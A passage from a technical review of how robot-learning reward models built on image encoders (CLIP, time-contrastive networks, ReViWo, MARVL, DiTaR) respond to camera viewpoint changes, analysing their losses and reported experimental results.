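Rendering the same execution from two viewpoints in the ManiSkill simulator, with correct parallax and occlusion, changed the overall reward by 3.2% for DiTaR and 18.5% for ReWiND. This is the paper's most direct measurement of a view offset, though it covers only two of the four models and a simulated scene. In one example, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and switching cameras changed DiTaR's mean reward by 0.4% and ReWiND's by 29.0%. ReWiND scored most of that execution lower from the second camera.

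The 1.25-fold zoom, which changed VIPER's mean reward by 314%, was also a single example. The reward curves over time are more informative than that percentage. They show that the zoom lowered VIPER's reward and raised Diffusion Reward's for much of the video. ReWiND's reward still rose as the robot approached the button, but it stayed below its level for the original video. A policy could still learn from that rise, but a rule that ends the attempt when the reward passes a fixed threshold might never take effect.

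### How CLIP groups its images

These changes may come partly from the encoder. Zhou and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings of five MetaWorld tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer, and found that they grouped by camera rather than by task.

The plot uses t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours among the original embeddings stay close together. If the plot is faithful, an image's nearest neighbours are mostly images of other tasks from the same camera, rather than images of the same task from another camera. This would be a serious problem for a reward based on similarity to a goal image, because a robot doing the wrong task could score higher than one doing the right task if only the first was filmed from the goal image's viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own results, and suggest that many models rely on visual similarity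 that depends on the viewpoint.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Distances between separate groups in a t-SNE plot mean little, and Zhou and colleagues give no numerical measure of the grouping. Counting how often an image's nearest neighbour comes from the same camera would be more convincing. The five tasks also look alike, since they share a robot arm and differ only in a small object. CLIP was poor at matching these images to their instructions, so its embeddings may have held too little information about the task to group by it even with a fixed camera. The plot also shows embeddings rather than rewards. The paper's camera-switching test shows the reward itself, but only as a curve with no summary statistic.

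### Wrong scores and lost order

The tests show that a wrong score and a wrong order are separate faults. GPT-5 gave wrong scores in the right order, as did ReWiND in the zoom example. Tu and colleagues found the opposite case on simulated cube-picking, where the original Robometer's error stayed between 0.19 and 0.22 across four groups of cameras while its rank correlation over time varied from 0.48 to 0.57. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had both faults.

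The size of each fault also varies widely between models. Across the 13 off-the-shelf models that Zhang and colleagues tested, moving the camera changed the error by between −0.9 and +24.3. Rank correlation rose by as much as 5.0 points and fell by as much as 64.5. The largest fall left InternVL3.5-14B with a correlation of −40.3, meaning that it tended to score later moments lower. Neither a model's size nor its performance when the cameras match reliably predicts its performance when they differ. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had almost the same rank correlation with matching cameras (84.1 and 83.9), but with different cameras GPT-5-mini's rose to 89.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell to 50.7.

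## Encoders trained by matching simultaneous views

CLIP's training does not specifically encourage similar embeddings for two views of one scene. An early way to encourage this was to film a task with two cameras at once. Two frames from the same instant show the same physical state, so training can make their embeddings similar without anyone labelling the state. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build a robot reward in *Time-Contrastive Networks*. They filmed people pouring liquids with two smartphones, one from the pourer's point of view and one moving freely around the scene, and trained an encoder that reduces each frame to 32 numbers.

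### The triplet loss

If training only minimises the distance between the embeddings of matched frames, an encoder can reach a perfect score by giving every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. A collapsed encoder is completely view-invariant, but a reward computed from it is useless because it is the same for every image.

Time-contrastive training adds a third frame to prevent this. Each training example has an anchor a from one camera, its match b from the other camera at the same instant, and a negative n from the anchor's camera at a different moment. If f gives the embedding of a frame, the loss is

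L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(b)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

The loss is zero when the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the match by at least the margin m, which was 0.2 in these experiments. A constant embedding makes both distances zero, so its loss is 0.2 on every triplet. An encoder that separates the two moments can reduce the loss to zero.

It matters which camera the negative comes from. Suppose an encoder gives each frame two numbers, p for task progress and w for the viewpoint. The two cameras differ in w by Δw, and the two moments differ in p by Δp. The anchor and its match then differ only in viewpoint, and the anchor and the negative only in progress, so zero loss requires

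Δw² + 0.2 ≤ Δp²

The loss requires a change of viewpoint to alter the embedding less than the passage of time does. If the negative came from the other camera, its squared distance from the anchor would be Δp² + Δw², where Δp is the difference due to time and Δw is the difference due to viewpoint. The Δw² would cancel against the same term in the positive's distance, so the loss would not limit the size of the view component.

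Even with the right negatives, the loss limits the view component but doesn't remove it. If Δp is 1, any Δw up to about 0.89 gives zero loss. Negatives from nearby moments, where Δp is smaller, set a tighter limit. Sermanet and colleagues take every negative from the same recording. These frames show the same background and cup, so the encoder has to separate them by what has changed, such as the hand's pose or the liquid's level.

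### From distance to reward

To set the robot a task, a person performs it once in front of a single camera. At each time step, the reward depends on the distance D between the embedding of the robot's current image and the embedding of the demonstration at the same step:

r = −αD² − β√(c + D²)

Here α and β are weights and c is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration and gives large corrections early in training. When the robot is close to the demonstration, the square-root term behaves almost like plain distance, so small improvements still raise the reward. Because the formula compares the two videos step by step, a robot that does everything correctly but more slowly than the person loses reward.

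A leftover view component does most harm at close range. Suppose the robot's camera adds a fixed component of length 0.5, at right angles to everything that concerns the task. The squared term drops by the same amount at every step, so the best behaviour under that term stays the same, but the square-root term flattens. With β = 1 and c negligible, reducing the task-related distance from 0.2 to 0.1 would normally raise the square-root term by 0.1. With the extra component, it rises by only 0.029.

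### The pouring experiment

In 2017, a real robot arm learned to pour using an encoder trained by matching simultaneous views. The encoder learned from about an hour of multi-view video, split evenly among people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and robot arms handling cups. The arm, a KUKA, then learned to pour beads from one video of a person pouring liquid. After 10 rounds of 10 attempts each, it consistently poured most of the beads. With a different demonstration, it needed 20 rounds.

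The arm failed when the reward came from encoders trained on the same videos without pairing the cameras. One of these encoders was a single-view version of the same method, which matches each anchor frame with a frame from the same camera within 0.2 seconds. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the embedding was also part of the controller's input. It does show that the reward could work despite the difference between the demonstrator's camera and the robot's, but the researchers did not measure how the reward changes when the robot's own camera moves.

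They also tested the encoders without a robot. For each frame of one pouring video, they found the frame in another video whose embedding was nearest. The alignment error is the time between that frame and the moment that actually corresponds, as a percentage of the video segment's length. The other columns show how often the two frames differed in an attribute that a person had labelled.

| Encoder | Alignment error (%) | Error on hand contact (%) | Error on liquid in the cup (%) |
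|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1 | 49.9 | 48.4 |
| Standard image-recognition features | 29.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Time-contrastive, single view | 25.8 | 12.6 | 31.9 |
| Time-contrastive, two views | 18.8 | 7.8 | 31.5 |

Pairing the cameras clearly improved the alignment and the recognition of hand contact. It made almost no difference to the recognition of liquid in the cup, which is the closest of these measures to task progress.

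The evidence on viewpoints outside the training set comes from another task, in which a network predicted robot joint angles from images of a person. The network was trained on views from cameras at 0°, 60° and 120°. Its error was higher at 30°, 90° and 150°, but still lower than that of a model trained only on human labels. The method also had practical drawbacks, since it needed synchronised video and the researchers trained a separate encoder for each task.

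Later work continued to use distance between embeddings as a reward. According to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), XIRL aligns videos of the same task performed by different bodies and rewards a robot for getting closer to a goal embedding. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of collaboration between people and AI agents, uses a time-contrastive embedding to estimate progress by the distance from the first frame. That distance rose smoothly along both training and test trajectories. This checks whether the embedding captures order in time, but an embedding can do so and still depend on the camera.

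### Training against a viewpoint classifier

Another approach, *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017), needs no simultaneous frames. It trains a network to extract features from images and passes them to two classifiers. The first takes the features of two images four steps apart and predicts whether they show expert behaviour. Its estimated probability is the robot's reward. The second predicts whether an image comes from the expert's environment or the robot's, which have different camera angles.

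The features have to help the expert classifier and make the environment classifier fail. During training, each classifier passes back a gradient, the signal used to update the feature extractor. The researchers reverse the sign of the environment classifier's gradient before it reaches the extractor, so that classifier learns to tell the environments apart while the extractor learns to make this harder. A weight λ sets the strength of the reversed gradient.

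This method can collapse too, because the environment classifier could do no better than chance if the features were constant. Only the expert classifier's loss counteracts this collapse. When λ was too high, training destroyed information so quickly that the reward could no longer be accurate. When λ was too low, learning was slower and the features still depended on the environment.

The method learned reasonable policies on three simple simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. In the point and arm tasks, the cameras were about 40° apart and the target's colour also differed, so the classifier was not responding to viewpoint alone. On the point task, the final reward fell roughly in proportion to the angle between the cameras. For the pendulum, the researchers changed only the colour, because they found that changing the camera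 angle left the features with too little information. They attribute this to the lack of a target point.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, explain why removing all information about the camera can also remove information about the task. Success is usually more common in the expert's videos than in the robot's, so any feature that encodes success also carries some information about which camera took the picture. Suppose half the images come from each camera, and 80% of the expert's images but only 20% of the robot's show success. A feature that encodes only success then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the camera, so a constraint of zero bits would rule it out.

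Stadie and colleagues reduce the problem by including failed attempts from the expert's environment, but the proportion of failures would have to match the robot's failure rate, which changes as it learns. Their fixed penalty also does not force the features' information about the environment to exactly zero. Cetin and Celiktutan instead require near-zero information only on recordings in which nobody is attempting the task. On the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, they allow anything under 1 bit, which only stops the features from identifying the environment perfectly.

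### Contrastive encoders since then

Most recent encoders that match camera views provide input to policies, and their tests measure whether the robot succeeds, not whether a reward stays the same when the camera moves. The tests still show where matching fails.

Matching assumes that both cameras show much the same thing. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a time-contrastive encoder trained on a front camera and a wrist camera, and the policies using it failed most of the simulated tasks. The researchers attribute these failures to collapse. Once the gripper holds an object, successive wrist images look nearly identical, so the negatives are too similar to the anchors. The triplet loss then helps little, because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the three embeddings approach one another. With more similar viewpoints,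 the policies had some success. The group's own method guards against collapse by reconstructing images.

Viewpoint matching may also add little when the camera doesn't move. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added time-contrastive training to a large robot policy and measured success on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Success rose from 48.2% to 50.0% with matching across cameras and to 50.3% with matching within one camera. The paper's own loss, which trains the model to represent images similarly when the robot's arm and gripper are in similar positions, raised success to 53.0%. That loss was tested only on policies, and it would have a weakness as a reward because the arm can be in the same position whether or not it has knocked a cup over.

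Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, avoid the need for synchronised video by using static scenes. In simulation they pause a task and take 10 pictures of the same state, and in the real world they film scenes in which nothing moves. Their loss resembles the triplet loss, with a margin of 0.5. Half of each training batch comes from one task, because otherwise the encoder might learn to tell tasks apart and miss the smaller differences between states. When trained with the DROID dataset, their policies put a pen in a cup in 60% of attempts from changed viewpoints and a book in a container in 70%, both 40 points higher than with ordinary training on the same data.

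Those policies also used an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict the relative position of two cameras, so the encoder has to retain information about viewpoint. A small network on top of the encoder produces the embeddings that are matched across views. Yang and colleagues tested only policies, but a reward built on this design would have to measure distance in the small network's output, because distances in the encoder's output would still depend on the camera.

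The clearest evidence that negatives can prevent total collapse and still leave out what matters comes from Patil, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *AnyViewDex*. Their encoder compares a fixed camera's image with images from randomly placed cameras and has to pick out the one from the same moment. If s₁ is the similarity to the correct image and s₁ to s_N are the similarities to all N candidates, the loss, called InfoNCE, is

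L = −ln [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar candidates. A constant embedding makes every candidate equally likely and gives a loss of ln N, so it is again a poor solution. The table shows the success rates of simulated robot hands, in per cent, when the training used randomly placed cameras with and without two additions: view matching, and a loss for predicting the object's 3D coordinates.

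| Training | Lift cube | Pick and place | Close laptop lid | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cameras only | 26.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| With view matching | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.0 |
| With coordinate prediction | 22.0 | 33.2 | 22.0 | 35.2 |
| With both | 53.0 | 72.4 | 92.1 | 96.0 |

View matching alone helped only with the button, which is always in the same place. Patil and colleagues call this failure spatial collapse, in which the encoder matches the general content of the views but loses the positions of objects. A negative example from another simulation may differ in its colours or the pose of the hand, so the encoder can reject it without locating the cube. On a real robot hand, success was 8.3% with view matching alone, 30.2% with neither view matching nor coordinates as a training target, and 76.7% with both. The researchers acknowledge that another detailed training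 target might have helped as much as coordinates did.

*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) requires only the action, future robot state and value label to match across two views, while the predicted image may change with the camera. The method still assumes that both views show enough of the task. The paper defines robustness by the policy's actions.

Patil and colleagues trained their policies with the benchmarks' standard rewards and never used their embedding as a reward. In one of their plots, embeddings of a single attempt seen from three cameras stayed close together for most of the task but separated near the end, possibly because the hand hid different things from each camera. They caution that such plots show only coarse structure. If the separation is real, a reward based on distance to a goal embedding would depend most on the camera as the robot finished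 the task.

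## Encoders that separate the scene from the viewpoint

Matching views trains an encoder to leave out the viewpoint but does little to make it keep the positions of objects, which is why the encoder that Patil and colleagues tested lost them. A design with two encoders is intended to separate out the viewpoint while keeping those positions. One encoder turns the image into a scene code, meant to hold the physical state, and the other turns it into a view code, meant to hold the viewpoint. A third network, the decoder, is trained to draw an image from the two codes. If the scene code doesn't contain the position of the cube, the decoder can't draw the cube in the right place and the loss goes up.

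Two codes may not separate the information if both come from the image that the decoder has to reproduce, because the networks can put the whole image into one code and leave the other unused. *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them* (2017) describes this failure as a shortcut. The usual remedy is to take the codes from different images. *Dual Swap Disentangling* (2018) takes two images that share an attribute, swaps the part of their codes reserved for that attribute, and still requires the decoder to reproduce both originals.

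Suppose a robot's camera views a drawer from the left or the right, and the drawer is open or closed. To generate an image of the open drawer from the left, the decoder gets the scene code from an image of the open drawer taken from the right and the view code from an image of the closed drawer taken from the left. Neither image is the target, so the decoder has to get the drawer's state from the scene code and the camera's position from the view code. Training requires knowing which images share a state and which share a viewpoint, but not where the cameras are.

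### ReViWo

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning View-Invariant World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, built a robot controller called ReViWo on this design. Let o(i, n) be the image of state i from viewpoint n, S the scene encoder and V the view encoder. To rebuild o(i, n), the decoder receives the scene code of the same state from another viewpoint j, and the view code of another state m from viewpoint n. The loss is

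L = −ln p( o(i, n) | S(o(i, j)), V(o(m, n)) ) + λ₁L_VQ + λ₂L_contrastive

The first term is small when the decoder gives the true image a high probability. The contrastive term pulls together scene codes from the same state and pushes apart those from different states. It does the same for view codes, grouping them by viewpoint. L_VQ trains a step that replaces each part of the scene code with the nearest of 512 learned vectors. An image has 64 patches, and choosing one of 512 vectors takes 9 bits, which limits the scene code, but not the view code, to 576 bits.

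Most of the training images came from two simulators, MetaWorld (112,040 images) and Panda-Gym, with 20 cameras in each. Filming each state from every camera also avoids a problem that Cetin and Celiktutan found in adversarial training, where a feature that encodes success also reveals the camera. Here success is equally common from every camera, so removing information about the camera need not remove information about success.

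Pang and colleagues added about 10,000 images of a real robot without view labels. Without the labels, they could not pick out a different state from the same viewpoint, so both encoders received the same state and the shortcut became possible again. To limit it, they gave these images a different weight in the loss. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) describes another ambiguity, which no learning algorithm can remove when the labels are this weak. If training never combines a view code with a different scene, the same code could mean "from the left" in one scene and "from the right" in another, and the decoder could still reproduce every training image. The extra images still mostly helped in practice. When the camera had moved, they raised success at opening a door from 22.8% to 42.2% and at opening a drawer from 30.6% to 55.0%.

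After training the encoders, the researchers trained a world model, which predicts the next scene code from the current one and the robot's action. The policy learned from both recorded attempts and attempts simulated by the world model. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict the recorded reward. They reported the policy's success rates but did not test whether the reward model's predictions stay the same when the camera moves.

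The table gives percentage success rates on three MetaWorld tasks. One test moved the camera 10° around the scene, and the other moved it continuously while the robot attempted the task, to imitate shaking. The masked autoencoder is the single-encoder method of Seo and colleagues, adapted to the same training data.

| Task | Encoder | Training camera | Moved 10° | Shaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | ReViWo | 91.1 | 42.2 | 19.4 |
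| Open door | Masked autoencoder | 66.7 | 21.7 | 9.4 |
| Open door | Ordinary autoencoder | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Open drawer | ReViWo | 92.8 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Open drawer | Masked autoencoder | 87.2 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Open drawer | Ordinary autoencoder | 94.4 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Close window | ReViWo | 98.9 | 71.7 | 23.3 |
| Close window | Masked autoencoder | 100.0 | 87.8 | 27.2 |
| Close window | Ordinary autoencoder | 98.9 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

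ReViWo kept much more of its success than the ordinary autoencoder when the camera moved, but it was far from invariant. Moving the camera 10° cut its success at opening the door by more than half, and shaking the camera cut it by almost four fifths. On the window task, the masked autoencoder did better than ReViWo under both disturbances, using only one encoder.

The researchers tested ReViWo on a real ALOHA robot that had to pick up a bottle and put it on a plate. They moved two of the three cameras by 15° sideways and 15° vertically, and left the gripper camera in place. A policy using ReViWo's scene encoder completed the task in 60% of attempts before the move and 50% after it. A standard imitation-learning policy fell from 60% to zero. Each condition had 10 attempts, so ReViWo's drop was one attempt.

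### Results from other groups

Two later papers compared ReViWo with their own methods and reported less favourable results. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) trained it on 10 viewpoints spread over a half circle and tested it on 15 others. Its success rate at lifting a block was 83% from the training viewpoints and 38% from the new ones. A standard image-recognition network, fine-tuned in the same way, reached 97% and 77%.

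On four harder tasks, ReViWo succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer even from the training viewpoints, so viewpoint can't be the main cause of the failure. A more likely cause is that the scene code had lost details the policy needed. Jeong and colleagues' comparison put ReViWo at a disadvantage in preserving detail, because it used images of 64 by 64 pixels and gave every method an embedding of 128 numbers. The original ReViWo uses 64 numbers for each of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all.

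They also measured how strongly the embeddings group by camera, which a t-SNE plot can't do. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours among the embeddings and calculated the entropy of the cameras those neighbours came from. With 25 cameras, perfect mixing gives ln 25, or 3.22. ReViWo scored 1.83 on the new viewpoints before policy training, equivalent to an even mixture of about six cameras, so its scene codes still contained a good deal of information about the viewpoint.

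*ManiVID-3D* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on 10 simulated tasks with the camera placed up to 60° to either side. ReViWo averaged 57.6% success, close to the masked autoencoder's 55.9%, while the paper's own method reached 94.5%. Its encoder also produces two codes, but it uses 3D points measured by a depth camera and has no decoder. A contrastive loss matches one code across cameras, another makes the second code differ between cameras, and a third penalises overlap between the two codes.

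The split contributed little there. Average success across three tasks was 92.9% with the full method and 89.5% without the two losses that create and separate the view code. Removing the network that first moves the 3D points into a common coordinate frame cut success to 57.1%. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024) uses contrastive losses to give each camera a shared code and a private one, so that a policy can cope with losing some of its cameras.

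### Applying the design to a CLIP reward

Zhou and colleagues used the two-encoder design to steady a reward. Their system, MARVL, starts with two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one for the scene code and one for the view code. Each code has 512 numbers. The decoder is about a tenth the size of an encoder. After training, they discard the decoder and the view encoder, so computing the reward requires only one image encoder, as with ordinary CLIP.

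The fine-tuning data consist of 500 images from MetaWorld. The researchers took moments from random trajectories across several tasks and rendered each in simulation from several viewpoints. The program labeled each image with its scene and view, so nobody had to annotate the images by hand.

Fine-tuning has three stages of 30 epochs (passes through the data) and takes about two hours. In the first stage, the encoders stay fixed while the decoder learns to draw images from their codes. The second stage unfreezes the last four blocks of the encoders and applies the other losses. The third gradually strengthens the loss that keeps scene codes aligned with CLIP's text embeddings. Training the decoder first makes sense because an untrained decoder would pass nearly random gradients back to the encoders, which could damage what CLIP had learned.

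### What each loss contributes

Write s(i, m) and v(i, m) for the scene and view codes of scene i from viewpoint m, and D for the decoder. The total loss is

L = L_recon + λ₁L_shuffle + λ₂L_consistency + λ₃L_clip

Zhou and colleagues did not remove the losses one at a time in their experiments, so readers have to infer each loss's contribution from the formulas.

**Cross-reconstruction.** The decoder rebuilds the image of scene i from viewpoint m, using a scene code from viewpoint n and a view code from scene j:

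ô = D( s(i, n), v(j, m) )

L_recon = ‖ô − o(i, m)‖₁ + 0.05 · LPIPS(ô, o(i, m))

The first part adds up the differences between pixels. LPIPS compares the two images using features from a pretrained vision network, so it is more sensitive to visible structure.

Without this loss, the encoder could give every image of the drawer task the same scene code. The codes would agree across viewpoints and match the right instruction, and all three remaining losses could be low, but the reward would stay constant while the drawer opened. Of the four losses, only cross-reconstruction requires different codes for an open drawer and a closed one. The published settings also list weights for contrastive terms that are not in the formula. These terms would also discourage identical codes by pushing the codes of different scenes apart.

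Cross-reconstruction preserves small objects less well than large ones. MARVL's images have 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. If a 12 × 12-pixel button moves by its own width, at most 288 pixels change, or 0.6% of the image, so drawing the button in the wrong place adds very little to the reconstruction loss. The reconstructions that Zhou and colleagues show preserve the pose of the arm but lose fine detail.

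**Code swapping.** This loss compares the decoder's output before and after one code is replaced by another that should be equivalent:

L_shuffle = ‖D(s(i, n), v(i, m)) − D(s(i, m), v(i, m))‖² + ‖D(s(i, m), v(j, m)) − D(s(i, m), v(i, m))‖²

The first part swaps in a scene code from another viewpoint, and the second swaps in a view code from another scene. Neither swap should change the drawing. Both parts compare one drawing with another rather than with the real image, so blur common to both drawings cancels out.

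If the decoder drew every image perfectly, cross-reconstruction alone would guarantee this. With a blurry decoder, small leaks would be harder to correct without the swap loss, because the reconstruction error mixes them with the blur. The swap loss isn't enough on its own either, since a decoder that always drew the same picture would bring it to zero.

**Feature consistency.** The reconstruction and swap losses act on the decoder's drawings, but the reward uses the scene code directly. Suppose the scene code contains task progress p and a view component w. The decoder can take the viewpoint from the view code and ignore w. Both losses could then be zero with w still in the scene code, where it would change the cosine similarity just as before. The consistency loss closes this gap by comparing the codes themselves:

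L_consistency = [1 − cos(s(i, m), s(i, n))] + ¼[1 − cos(v(i, m), v(j, m))]

The view part has the smaller weight, which fits its role, because the view code never enters the reward.

Even a small remaining loss allows a noticeable view offset. If two scene codes have cosine similarity c, their similarities to an instruction can differ by up to √(2(1 − c)), which is 0.14 for c = 0.99. Guaranteeing an offset below 0.01 would require a similarity above 0.99995. These are worst cases, in which the difference between the codes lies entirely along the direction of the instruction's embedding.

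**Text alignment.** The last loss is InfoNCE again, with instructions as the candidates:

L_clip = −ln [ exp(s · tᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(s · tₖ/τ) ]

where tᵢ is the embedding of the correct instruction and τ is 0.07. Without it, nothing would tie the scene codes to the text. Fine-tuning could rotate all the scene codes together and the decoder could undo the rotation before drawing. The other three losses would not change, but the cosine similarity with the instruction could become meaningless. Starting from CLIP's weights makes so complete a failure unlikely, though the codes could still drift.

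The text-alignment loss doesn't train the encoder to track progress, because it pulls images from the start and end of a task towards the same instruction. Giving it too much weight could therefore make the reward change too little over the course of a task. Cross-reconstruction counters this because it tends to keep the representations of those images apart.

### How well the reward holds up

Zhou and colleagues isolate the camera's effect on the reward better than the ReViWo experiments could. Their policy reads the exact positions of the robot and objects from the simulator instead of using images, so moving the camera can change the reward but not the policy's input. In ReViWo's tests, a failure could also come from a change in what the policy sees.

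The most direct test switches to a random camera every five steps of an expert trajectory. The unmodified model's reward swung widely with these switches, while the scene encoder's reward stayed steady and continued to follow the task. The results are plotted without a summary statistic, so the size of the remaining view offset isn't given. Comparing the spread in reward across views at each step with the reward's rise over the whole task would measure it.

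An expert trajectory also can't show whether the reward follows the drawer or only the arm. The arm could move the same way even if the handle slipped out of the gripper. This matters because the reconstructions preserve the arm better than fine detail. Switching cameras during failed attempts would show whether the reward stays steady across views and still responds to the object.

In a second test, MARVL trained policies with three camera set-ups on two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer. All the policies reached high success rates, with small differences early in training. The reward is therefore usable from each of the three positions, but the test doesn't show whether the scores agree across positions, because each policy was trained on scores from only one camera. For example, if one position added the same amount to every score, the best behaviour in attempts of fixed length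 would not change.

A policy can also reach a high success rate despite errors in the visual score. It receives 1 from the simulator when it succeeds, regardless of the camera, plus 0.05 times the visual score. After MARVL's thresholding step, the visual score lies between 0 and 1, so an offset of 0.2 changes the reward by only 0.01 at one step. The visual reward can still matter over a long attempt. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a constant score of 1 would contribute at most 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 to the total discounted reward, more than a single success.

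Replacing the fine-tuned encoder with the original CLIP encoder consistently made learning worse. But besides removing viewpoint information, fine-tuning also trains CLIP to match simulator images to the right instructions. Images matched their own instructions only weakly before fine-tuning, and afterwards each image matched its own instruction best. The comparison involved no deliberate camera movement, so better matching could account for much of the gain. Fine-tuning another copy of CLIP on the same 500 images with the text loss alone would separate the two effects.

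The transfer test also can't show how much of the benefit comes from handling viewpoint, because it changes the whole appearance of the scene. Zhou and colleagues used the encoder without further training in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot arm and graphical style. MARVL kept high success rates there, while the version with unmodified CLIP did much worse. So the encoder learned something that applies beyond MetaWorld, which is impressive for 500 images.

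All these experiments were run in simulation, without real camera jitter or calibration errors. Switching between sharp rendered images every five steps is a severe change of view, but it doesn't reproduce the motion blur and small, continuous movements of a loose camera. ReViWo's shaking test is closer to that motion, and its policies' success rates fell more under shaking than after a fixed 10° camera move on all three tasks in the table.

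### Task direction projection

Some view information will remain in the scene code, so MARVL applies a second correction. It divides a task into stages and takes an image of the start and an image of the goal for each. If e_start and e_goal are their embeddings, the task direction is

d = e_goal − e_start

Task direction projection keeps changes along this direction and shrinks changes at right angles to it. An image whose embedding has moved by x from the start is treated as if it had moved by

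x′ = α (x · d / ‖d‖²) d + (1 − α) x

With MARVL's setting of α = 0.8, the part of x along d stays the same and the perpendicular part shrinks to a fifth of its length. The reward is the cosine similarity between the corrected image embedding and the instruction's embedding, which goes through a similar projection.

The idea builds on a correction by Rocamonde and colleagues, who derived a direction from two sentences, one describing the goal and one describing the scene in general, such as "a humanoid robot". They cautioned that such a direction may not capture everything relevant. MARVL's results on opening a drawer fit that warning. Training was slower and less successful without projection, but very strong projection made the results less consistent.

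The filter keeps the part of a viewpoint change that lies along d and shrinks the rest. Suppose d has length 1 and moving the camera shifts the embedding by 0.10 along d and 0.28 at right angles to it. The filter reduces the perpendicular part to 0.056 but leaves the 0.10 unchanged, so the reward changes as if the robot had completed a tenth of the stage.

Such an overlap is plausible because a camera that slides sideways can shift a cube in the image as much as a push does. If an encoder registers the cube's position in the image, its embedding may then move in the same direction for both. If the start and goal images come from slightly different cameras, d can also include the change in viewpoint directly. MARVL can use an image generator to make its goal images, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these sometimes contain small geometric inconsistencies.

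Their mathematical argument for the projection doesn't cover this case. They define noise as whatever is perpendicular to d, so any view change along d counts as signal. Under this definition, they show that the signal-to-noise ratio, measured as squared length, improves by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², which is 25 for α = 0.8. They also assume that movement along d increases with task progress on average, which may not hold when the camera moves.

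Viewpoint can also interfere with the switch between stages. MARVL moves to the next stage when the similarity between the current image and the stage's goal image exceeds 0.997, which corresponds to an angle of about 4.4° between their embeddings. If the robot has reached the goal but a new camera adds a perpendicular component 8% as long as the embedding, the unprojected similarity stays just below the threshold. MARVL would then keep scoring the robot against a stage it had already finished.

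## Encoders that keep only task-relevant change

ReViWo and MARVL learned to remove the viewpoint by training mainly on simulated images labeled by scene and camera. Ordinary robot videos rarely have such labels. DiTaR, the reward model from Li and colleagues whose reward changed least in their camera tests, uses only the written instruction that comes with each video as a label. Its training aims to keep what the task needs and discard everything else together, including lighting, background and viewpoint.

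### Using the instruction to split a video

DiTaR works on clips of five frames. A frozen network from the video generator Wan compresses each clip into two blocks of 12,288 numbers each, V₀ for the clip's start and V₁ for what follows. DiTaR then trains a decoder to predict V₁ from V₀ and some much shorter inputs.

In the first stage, an encoder takes the clip and the instruction and produces a code of 128 numbers, z_irr. The decoder receives V₀, this code and the instruction:

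predicted V₁ = V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, instruction)

The loss is the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on the amount of information in the code. Because the decoder already has the instruction, repeating its meaning in the code would waste capacity. If the instruction is "open the drawer", the decoder can predict that the gripper will probably pull the handle. The code can then hold details missing from the instruction, such as a shadow crossing the table or camera shake.

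In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze the first encoder and the decoder. They remove the instruction from the decoder's input and put a second code, z_rel, in its place:

predicted V₁ = V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, z_rel)

Training now adjusts only the encoder that produces z_rel from the clip and the first code. This encoder has to extract from the video the information that the instruction used to supply in order to reduce the error again. The reward then depends on how predictable z_rel is and does not use z_irr directly.

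V₀ also shows the decoder the scene from the current camera's viewpoint, so neither code has to record where a stationary camera is. The codes only have to capture what changes during the clip.

### From the code to a reward

A third network learns how z_rel normally develops during a task. It is a rectified-flow model, a type of generative model that learns to recover data from noise. Training mixes the code with random noise ε,

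z_τ = (1 − τ) z_rel + τε

where τ sets the share of noise. The network receives this mixture, the five frames before the clip and the instruction, and estimates the original code. The residual e is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the actual code, averaged over several draws of noise. A small residual means that the robot's behaviour fits what the network has learned about the task.

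DiTaR turns the residual into a score, φ = exp(−e), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and approaches 0 as the error grows. The reward is the change in that score over four steps:

rₜ = φₜ − φₜ₋₄ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋₄)

If e falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.607 to 0.741, and the reward is the difference, 0.134. Each score uses only two draws of noise, but both scores use the same two, so much of the random error should cancel in the subtraction.

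This reward is positive when the behaviour fits the task better than it did four steps earlier. It does not estimate task progress, because a robot that works through a task in an equally predictable way from start to finish has a constant score and so gets zero reward before normalisation. When Li and colleagues used φ itself as the reward, policies learned more slowly to pull a coffee mug, open a tap and push a cube, but learned to turn a dial about equally well.

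The viewpoint can also affect the reward through the preceding frames. The predictor receives these frames in Wan's compressed form, with relevant and irrelevant content still mixed together. Even if z_rel contained nothing about the viewpoint, an unfamiliar camera angle could make the prediction worse and raise e. Leaving out the preceding frames would prevent this, but a version without them made little progress at pulling a handle.

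### Policies trained with the reward

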